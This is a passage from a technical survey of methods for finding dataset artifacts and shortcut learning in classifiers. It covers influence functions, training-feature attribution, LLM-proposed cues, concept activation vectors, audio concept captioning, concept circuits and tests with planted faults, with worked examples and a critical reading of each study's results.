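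Because the shift is small, the first term has grown from zero to about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of $L$, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as the parameters move. The second term is still close to $\epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient of the loss on a test example converts this shift into a change in that loss. Per unit of extra weight, the change is

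$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

Each of $N$ training examples has weight $1/N$ in the average. Removing one therefore means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, which changes the test loss by about $-I/N$.

For example, suppose a model predicts the same number for every input, and its loss is half the squared error. If 100 training values average 3, training sets the number to 3, and the Hessian is 1. For a training value of 13 and a test value of 2, the gradients are 3 − 13 = −10 and 3 − 2 = 1, so the influence is 10. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 13 would change the test loss by −0.1, and the actual change is −0.096. The loss falls because the 13 had pulled the prediction away from the test value.

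To use the formula, an investigator needs the training set and its class labels, because the loss on each training example depends on its label. Artifact labels aren't needed. The investigator also needs the model's gradients, so access to its answers alone is not enough. The test example needs a label too, but the model's own answer can serve as the label when the goal is to explain a prediction.

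The inverse Hessian is the expensive part. For a model with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it down by approximating only the product $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient for the test example. One of their methods repeats the step

$$v_j = v + (I - H)\,v_{j-1},$$

in which $I$ is the identity matrix, and estimates $H$ from one randomly chosen training example at a time. If $H$ were the number 0.5 and $v$ were 1, the results would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. The investigator can then reuse the product for every training example.

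The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang added a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it usable, then tested the result on an image network that hadn't finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. This result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

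Koh and Liang also used the method to trace an artifact they had created. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who hadn't, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause wasn't obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when the researchers measured each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

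Here a handful of examples caused the problem, but most artifacts appear in hundreds or thousands of examples. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the model barely changes, so they leave open how to estimate the effect of a large group of examples.

### Influential sentence pairs

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to BERT, a pretrained language model, and tested whether it works for groups of examples. They trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs labeled entailment or non-entailment. For each test pair, they removed the 10% of training examples that the method scored as most supporting the prediction, then retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6% on average, but barely changed when they removed a random 10% instead. Removing the examples scored as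 most opposing the prediction raised confidence by only 2.0%, so the scores were more informative about supporting examples.

The test pairs came from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Only half the pairs are entailments, so a model that treats overlap as proof of entailment gets the other half wrong. One pair had the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". An attribution map can highlight "secretary" or "encouraged", but it can't show that the sentences share words. The training pairs that most influenced the model's prediction for this pair were about unrelated subjects, such as price caps and a president's mother, but all of them had overlapping words. This suggested that the model might be using overlap instead of understanding the passive voice.

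To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's overlap $a$ against its influence score $s$ and fitted a curve:

$$a \approx c\,s^2 + b\,s + d .$$

If overlap is common among both the strongest supporting and opposing examples, the curve rises at both ends and $c$ is positive. $c$ averaged 0.0033 on HANS and 0.00065 on 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so overlap seems to matter much less for the kind of text the model trained on.

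They then inserted a negation into the hypotheses of the entailed HANS pairs, which made the pairs non-entailments. The coefficient for overlap dropped from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003. The model's reliance on one artifact therefore appears to depend on whether another is present.

However, the coefficient doesn't show whether the model followed the artifact. It was almost the same for HANS pairs that the model labelled as entailment and those it labelled as non-entailment. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model detected the overlap in both cases. They caution that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. The calculation also took about ten minutes per test pair on one graphics processor, even with most of BERT's layers frozen.

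### Combining influential examples with their important words

Someone still had to notice what the influential pairs had in common, and Han and colleagues already suspected overlap because earlier researchers had proposed it. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tried to make this step easier by marking the words responsible for each example's influence. They call the method *training-feature attribution*. In its basic form it works as follows:

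1. Choose a validation set, preferably one with difficult examples.
2. For each validation example $z_t$, score every training example $z_i$ by its influence, and keep those at the top and bottom of the ranking.
3. Within each of these training examples, score the words by the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} I(z_t, z_i)$, which measures how the influence would change if a word's numerical representation changed.
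4. Count which words score highest most often, or display the examples with their important words highlighted.
5. Change the suspected feature in validation examples and check whether the predictions change.

To save time, they used only BERT's last layer in the gradient-based influence calculation. They also tried replacing influence with a simpler ranking by similarity to the validation example, and replacing step 3 with a small classifier that learns which words distinguish the most and least influential examples.

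The first experiments tested whether the method could recover two known artifacts. Some IMDB film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which lets a model predict the sentiment without understanding the text. Changing the rating to the opposite extreme flipped the model's prediction for 38 of 100 test reviews. The other artifact was the word overlap in HANS. The table shows how often a rating was among the five highest-scoring words for a review, and how often the highest-scoring word in an influential sentence pair appeared in both sentences.

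| Method | Ratings found | Shared word ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78.0% | not applicable |
| Similarity with gradients | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| Similarity with a classifier | 99.0% | not reported |
| Influence with gradients | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Influence with integrated gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |

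The best combinations did very well, but the ranking of methods changed from one artifact to the other, so someone looking for an unknown artifact wouldn't know which combination to trust. Ordinary attribution maps were also quite good at finding ratings, because a rating is visible in the test review itself.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for new artifacts. In tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the method highlighted "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". Hiding "white" changed the prediction for 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, and hiding "you" did so for 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. Punctuation is a convincing artifact, but the evidence on "white" is harder to interpret because "white trash" is an insult, so the word may sometimes be a legitimate clue.

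In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the influential training examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" The researchers rephrased these questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. The model therefore handled this form of question badly, but the form doesn't meet the researchers' definition of an artifact because it wasn't tied to either answer.

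Their user study tested whether people could find artifacts with these tools. They altered film reviews so that certain neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns indicated the sentiment in the training data but not in the test data. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each completed three tasks, with a different method and type of artifact each time. The students saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could try their own inputs. They had to name the artifact words and the label associated with them.

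| Method | Artifacts identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Influence with gradients | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Influential examples alone were almost useless, and most participants gave up early. Highlighting the words helped a lot, although with nine participants the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is uncertain. With the best method, participants still missed more than half the artifacts, even though the researchers had told them to look for words that correlated with sentiment.

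The study also made the search easier by using test reviews that already contained the artifacts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say in their abstract that the method works "when a challenging validation set is available", and they call constructing such a set the biggest challenge for approaches of this kind. In the user study, the artifacts appeared in both positive and negative test reviews, which led to model errors, and participants saw only those errors. In the IMDB test, all 100 reviews contained a rating. An investigator who didn't yet suspect ratings would have had no reason to select those reviews.

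### Proposing and testing cues automatically

A language model can suggest which patterns to look for. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gave GPT-4o small batches of training texts without their labels and asked it to propose surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. A computer can then test the pattern on thousands of texts without human annotation.

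For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether each pattern was associated with a class label, corrected for the large number of tests, and repeated the test on held-out data. They kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

The next step is to check the model's predictions for signs that it uses these patterns. This requires texts that contain a cue but whose true label differs from the one the cue suggests. If the model relies on the cue, it should wrongly predict the suggested label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue.

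Suppose the cue is "never" and the suggested label is contradiction. There are 200 texts that contain "never" but are not contradictions, and the model calls 60 of them contradictions. Among 1,000 other non-contradictions without the word, it makes this mistake 100 times. The rates are 30% and 10%, and the pooled rate is 160 out of 1,200, or 13.3%. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{\sqrt{0.133 \times 0.867 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 7.6 .$$

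*UNMASK* requires a one-sided p-value below 0.01, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.33, so this cue passes easily.

This test requires class labels, because only the labels show which texts contradict the cue. It also fails if too few texts do. With the same rates but only 10 such texts, $z$ drops to about 2.1 and the cue no longer passes. If every text containing "never" is labeled a contradiction, no texts contradict the cue and the first rate can't be calculated, even though the model may rely on the word completely.

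The last step changes the text. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while preserving the correct label, code confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how the probability of the suggested label changes from the original $x$ to the edited text $x'$:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid x') - p(\text{label} \mid x).$$

*UNMASK* counts a cue as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. In principle, this step doesn't need texts that contradict the cue, because removing "never" from a genuine contradiction is also informative. However, *UNMASK* applies this step only to cues that have passed the screening test.

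They tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. All ten cues passed the screening for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are five of the ten:

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio in the data | Change for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
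| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolute terms, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The point is sound, but this cue is a poor example because the test had only 27 edited texts and, by their calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The drop for BERT was almost as large as the drop for negation, so it remains unclear whether BERT uses the cue.

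As a control, they applied the method to film reviews, where the cues were words such as "excellent" and "terrible". The edits showed no reliance on any of the 13 cues that had enough data. They expected this because sentiment words are central to the task. But an edit that preserves the sentiment may replace "excellent" with another word of praise, and the prediction would then stay the same even if the model depended entirely on such words.

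A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label. But the edits often removed several cues together, so the measured changes are upper limits on the effect of each cue. The method also finds only what a line of code can express, so it misses features such as topic or writing style.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied *UNMASK* to online comments labelled as toxic or not. Without labels for the groups mentioned in the comments, it found cues for six of the data set's eight identity categories, missing only "male" and "female". The ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults, so they covered none of the eight categories. Using the cues to retrain BERT's last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier study had achieved with group labels assigned by people.

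Of the ten cues for toxic comments, the use of words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect when removed. This shows that the models depend on these words, but insults are reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

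## What the methods require from labels and from people

*UNMASK* needs class labels, but some input-based methods don't need a labelled data set. The table lists what each method needs besides a trained model, though counting words doesn't need a model. The last row covers concept activation vectors, which measure how a model responds to a concept that the investigator defines with examples.

| Method | Inputs | Class labels | Training set | Artifact labels or concept examples | What a person does |
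|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | One, and the output to explain | No | No | No | Reads the map |
| SpRAy | Many from each class | To sort the inputs | No | No | Works out what a cluster shares |
| Ranking images by a unit | Many from each class | To sort the inputs | No | No | Compares the top images |
| Slice discovery | A validation set with some mistakes | To identify the mistakes | No | No | Explains a group of mistakes |
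| Word counts | The texts to check | To count words by label | Yes, if it is the set to check | No | Judges the listed words |
| Influence functions | One test input | To compute the loss | Yes | No | Finds what influential examples share |
| Training-feature attribution | A validation set, preferably difficult | To compute the loss | Yes | No | Reads the highlighted words |
| Concept activation vectors | Many from one class | To select the inputs | No | Concept examples | Chooses the concept and collects examples |

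Attribution maps need no labels. SpRAy and unit rankings use class labels only to sort the samples, so the model's own predictions could replace them, as they did in Singla and Feizi's ranking. Slice discovery needs true labels, because if the model's predictions served as the labels, none of them would count as a mistake. Only concept activation vectors need someone to supply examples of the suspected feature.

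### Models that learned without class labels

Models trained without class labels can also show Clever Hans behaviour. A 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by researchers at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, examined several such models (BIFOLD, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*). One was PubMedCLIP, a version of the image model CLIP adapted to medical images. It correctly represented similar lung X-rays as similar, but largely because they shared text annotations.

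PubMedCLIP doesn't assign X-rays to classes, so the researchers explained the similarity between two images. They used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that shows which pixels in the two images jointly make them similar. Suppose a model describes each X-ray by two numbers, one for the lungs and one for printed text, and measures similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. If both X-rays have 1 for the lungs and 3 for the text, their similarity is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and 9 of that comes from the text. This calculation doesn't require a diagnosis for either patient.

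PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, and BIFOLD warns that other models built on CLIP could have the same fault. The study also found that popular anomaly detectors, which look for unusual samples such as faulty products, scored images largely on fine detail irrelevant to the task. Images with less noise than usual could therefore make a detector treat everything as normal and miss real faults.

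Measuring how common such faults are can require labels even when finding one doesn't. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that every detector it covers shows Clever Hans behaviour in at least some cases. To quantify this, the researchers compared their maps with pixel-level annotations of the true anomalies.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in image search, where there is often no correct answer to compare the results with. The investigator supplies a query and a collection of images of one kind, such as people. One model captions the images, and another extracts the things that the captions mention. The method then compares how often each thing $e$ appears in the top search results and in the whole collection:

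$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

For the query "person", the image model AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3. Across the models tested, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction in a second collection of faces, which suggests they come from the models rather than from one data set.

Captions contain errors. If the captioning model mentions a thing in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected result is

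$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}(e) = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e).$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 11. Parent and colleagues conclude that the direction of the measured difference is right whenever the captioner does better than chance. However, the formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in the top results as in the whole collection. If the captioner is more likely to mention a smile in pictures the search model ranks highly, the method can produce a difference that doesn't exist.

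### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) to measure how much a model depends on an idea such as "striped". The investigator collects striped pictures and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations in some layer $l$. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV, $v_C^l$, is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the activations of the striped pictures.

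Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations for picture $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the function by which the rest of the network turns them into a score for class $k$. The *conceptual sensitivity* is the rate at which this score rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

The score for testing with CAVs (TCAV) is the fraction of the class's pictures, $X_k$, for which the sensitivity is positive:

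$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the gradient of the "horse" score for one picture is (2, −1), and the CAV for tags is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is their dot product, 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. If the sensitivity is positive for 90 of 100 horse pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivity, so a slight dependence on tags can score as high as a strong one.

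Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if the "concept" is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test removed it.

To test with TCAV whether a network associates dumbbells with arms, researchers used a search engine to collect 30 pictures for each concept. They found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. They already had reason to suspect arms because earlier researchers had generated images of what a network associates with dumbbells, and these showed an arm holding the weight. Researchers need a suspicion like this from another source before they can test it with TCAV.

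When an artifact is already suspected, a CAV may be more informative than attribution maps. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions whose reliability varied between networks. They estimated how much each network relied on the image from its accuracy on pictures without captions, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this estimate. They also showed attribution maps from two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. The workers rated the correct one higher only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

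*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that a CAV can point in the wrong direction even with good examples. Suppose one neuron responds to tags and to brightness, and another responds only to brightness. The classifier can detect tags best by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, which cancels out the brightness, so the CAV points along (1, −1). But adding a tag changes only the first neuron, so the correct direction is (1, 0). If a model's score is the second neuron's activation, adding a tag doesn't change it, yet the sensitivity along the CAV is −0.71.

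Pahde and colleagues instead subtract the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. In this example the result is (1, 0), provided the tagged pictures aren't also brighter. In tests with planted features, such as timestamps on 1% of melanoma pictures, this direction was closer to the true one in every layer they examined. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that CAVs can mix related concepts and can depend on where in the picture a concept appears. The investigator therefore has to choose examples carefully.

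*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a way to reduce the work of collecting labelled artifact samples. The investigator fits a first concept activation vector (CAV) to a few known artifact samples, which another method has to supply, and ranks the other samples by their similarity to it. A person then checks high-ranking samples that don't yet have an artifact label, and the investigator uses the corrected labels to fit a better CAV.

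Software can also propose directions without any examples. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use non-negative matrix factorisation to split the activations of image patches into recurring components. They expect a model that relies on water to miss waterbirds on land and to report waterbirds when a landbird is near water. For each mistake, they shift the activations one step in the direction that would correct it and record which components switch on or off. A component's bias score is

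$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\big),$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of missed cases in which the step switches the component on, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the net share of false alarms in which the step switches it off. If these are 0.7 and 0.6 for water, the score is 0.65, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55.

Suppressing the highest-scoring components raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points for the bird pictures and 10.4 for hair colour in CelebA. But on CelebA the components corresponded only weakly to gender, the artifact with known labels. "Label-free" in the paper's title means that the method needs no artifact labels. It still needs class labels to identify mistakes, and like slice discovery it fails if the artifact causes no mistakes in the audit set.

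### Noticing, naming and judging

"Human intervention" covers three acts that require different knowledge. Someone may *notice* that many maps are bright in the same corner. Someone then has to *name* the feature, by recognising that the corner contains a photographer's tag, and *judge* that a tag is not an acceptable reason to answer "horse". TCAV changes the usual order, because the investigator has to name the concept before the software can measure anything.

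Judging a medical sign, unlike judging a tag, can take a doctor. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For the mild grade 1, the model was relatively sensitive to a type of aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. This type of aneurysm indicates a higher grade, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give it less importance at grade 1. A person without medical training might have approved of the model's sensitivity to the aneurysm, since it is a symptom of the disease.

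The model also often graded mild cases as moderate. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with the finding, although a TCAV score for grade 1 can't show whether the aneurysms raise the score for grade 2 even more. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* likewise notes that a concept can be an artifact for some classes and valid evidence for others. Someone therefore has to judge each feature together with the class it supports, rather than rely on a list of forbidden features.

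A person can sometimes help correct a classifier without naming the feature it wrongly relies on. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which software alters a picture so that the classifier's answer changes. A "teacher" then decides whether the relevant feature has changed too. For example, if the software turns a blond woman into a blond man and the classifier switches to "not blond", the teacher sees that the hair is still blond, and the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label.

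This teacher needs to recognise blond hair but needn't realise that the classifier relies on gender. For tissue images, the teacher would need to recognise cancer cells. The method also needs class labels and a generator that makes realistic pictures. Human teachers are impractical for experiments with thousands of images, so Bender and colleagues also use "oracle" teachers, which are models with privileged information such as extra data without the spurious correlation. An investigator looking for an unknown artifact would rarely have such data.

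*S²COPE* (2026) automates the naming instead. In a collection of 29,967 skin images, coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. The software produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the patches. But the researchers used patch labels to choose which groups of descriptions to filter out, a choice a person would otherwise have to make. With this help, the filter found 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it selected contained one. After the classifier was retrained on the filtered data, inserting a patch into correctly classified malignant images caused errors in 59.9% of them, down from 74.9%.

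### Captioning the sounds behind a prediction

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, tried to automate both noticing and naming. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Divide a clip into segments of a tenth of a second, mask different segments, and record how the classifier's output changes. A simple model estimates each segment's importance from these changes.
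2. Keep roughly the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models, which accept sound as input, describe what remains.
4. Give each model's descriptions of 30 clips per class to an ordinary language model, and ask it for five concepts that recur in the class but not in other classes.
5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six models led to it.

To test this, they built five-class data sets from recordings with detailed labels. In each biased set, every clip of the target class also contained another sound, such as laughter with applause, that was absent from the other classes. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on clips with and without the accompanying sound. Each score below is the average of the classifier's recall on the target class and its recall on all other clips.

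| Class and accompanying sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |

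Four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, which suggests that they had learned to use it. The procedure clearly identified three of these four shortcuts. For birds it reported only a "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the clips to recognise it as wind. One of the six audio models identified wind, but the procedure discarded its answer because three models had to agree.

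These conditions were favourable because the accompanying sound was in every clip of its class, whereas only some of the horse pictures had tags. The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Bolaños and colleagues report none, but for a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the concepts included "beep" and "explosion". They attribute "explosion" to a misheard burst of applause, and "beep" to background music that the filtering had cut off abruptly. They present such concepts as evidence that the method can discover unexpected shortcuts. But the filtering may have created the beep, and they didn't test whether the classifier used the music.

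The procedure still needs clips sorted by class and a person to judge the concepts. The concepts listed for cars include male speech and an engine, and only someone who knows what the classifier is for can say which is a problem.

### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, go further and claim to discover spurious correlations automatically, "without human annotation". They train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce part of the computation in a vision transformer. At each layer it uses a dictionary of 6,144 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Every feature has an encoder vector $e$, which detects it, and decoder vectors $d$, which describe what it adds to the layers that follow. The connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

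$$w_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{l} d_{s,l}\Big) \cdot e_t ,$$

where $l$ runs over the layers between them. The connection is strong if $s$ adds what $t$ detects. Some features have a strong connection but are almost never active together, so the researchers multiply $w_{s \to t}$ by the fraction of cases in which both are active. A connection of 5 between features that are active together 1% of the time becomes 0.05, while a connection of 1 at 20% becomes 0.2. The resulting network of features is a *concept circuit*.

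The connections do reflect what the model uses. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly connected features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, whereas replacing random features didn't lower it.

To find artifacts, they take the feature with the most influence on a class score, then look for features that connect strongly to it but are rarely active on pictures of that class. This picked out bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car", which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found by inspecting images. The reported results cover only these two classes and don't include counts of false alarms or missed artifacts. They show that the method can recover two known artifacts, but not how well it would find new ones.

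Their rule also uses frequency instead of judgement to classify the features a model relies on. A feature counts as spurious if it rarely appears with the class and as "causal" if it often does. A legitimate but unusual view of a hummingbird could therefore count as spurious, while a hospital's token on every scan of a disease would count as causal. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three collections to avoid the bias of any single one, but this helps only if the other collections lack the artifact.

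The method needs pictures sorted by class, as well as a large collection to train the transcoder. A person also has to name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that interpreting the concepts requires human inspection.

They also used circuits to correct a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds. They extracted one circuit from pictures with water backgrounds and another from pictures with land backgrounds, then neutralised the features that the two didn't share. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for an earlier method in which a person selects the concepts to remove. The method selected features automatically, but only because the training pictures were already sorted by background, which requires artifact labels.

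## Whether inspection reveals an artifact nobody told the inspector about

In most tests of these methods, somebody already knew about the artifact. The wolf and husky experiment was an exception, but its pictures made the snow easy to notice. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which an engineer receives a trained model without knowing what might be wrong with it.

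### Models with a planted fault

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five bone-age categories, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. They planted three artifacts (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background), each of which marked a single class. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag on X-rays from children in the pre-puberty category.

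They then checked that the resulting models really used the artifact. If $j$ is the class that the artifact marks, the *spurious score* of a model $f$ is

$$P\big(f(x + \text{artifact}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x$ is a picture without the artifact. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to categories other than pre-puberty, and 900 of them switch to pre-puberty when the researchers add the tag. The score is 0.9.

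Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 for a planted artifact, and clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. The faulty models therefore followed the artifact nearly every time, which should make them easier to detect than a model that uses an artifact as a secondary cue.

### Comparing maps from faulty and clean models

The researchers tested four attribution methods. Besides the plain gradient and integrated gradients, they used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. Let $E_f(x)$ be the map for picture $x$, let $x^+$ be the same picture with the artifact, and let $G$ be an ideal map that gives all the importance to the artifact. With $S$ as a measure of similarity, their comparisons were

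$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known artifact} &= S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x^+),\, G\big)\\
\text{unknown artifact} &= S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x),\, E_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)\\
\text{false alarm} &= S\big(E_{\text{clean}}(x^+),\, E_{\text{faulty}}(x^+)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

A high value is good for a known artifact, because the map marks the right place. It is bad for an unknown artifact, because the faulty model's maps on ordinary pictures then look like a clean model's and give an inspector no reason for concern. A high false-alarm value is also bad, because a clean model's maps then look like a faulty model's. A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the clean model's map with $G$.

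For $S$ they used the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. It compares the images window by window. For windows $a$ and $b$ with average brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The index is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

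These are the results for bone age with the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known artifact | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown artifact | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps did mark the tag when it was in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the second row that the maps don't reveal the fault when the artifact is unknown. That conclusion fits guided backpropagation, but the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. Those scores are weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so by this measure the faulty model's maps were quite different from the clean model's. The same three methods scored 0.32 to 0.35 on knees and 0.39 to 0.42 on dogs.

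To interpret these figures, we would need to know how similar the maps of two clean models are, because networks trained from different random starting weights can produce different maps even if both have learned the task properly. If two clean models also scored about 0.37, the index would show no effect of the fault, whereas a score of 0.9 would show a large one. None of the measures includes this comparison.

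Even a large difference might not help an inspector, because SSIM doesn't measure whether a map looks suspicious. Two blank windows have a similarity of 1, so if 80 of 100 windows are blank in both maps and the other 20 are unrelated, the index is 0.8, even though the maps disagree about everything they highlight. Conversely, differences in faint background noise can produce a low index for two maps that a person would read the same way. The low scores therefore don't show whether an inspector would notice a problem from the maps.

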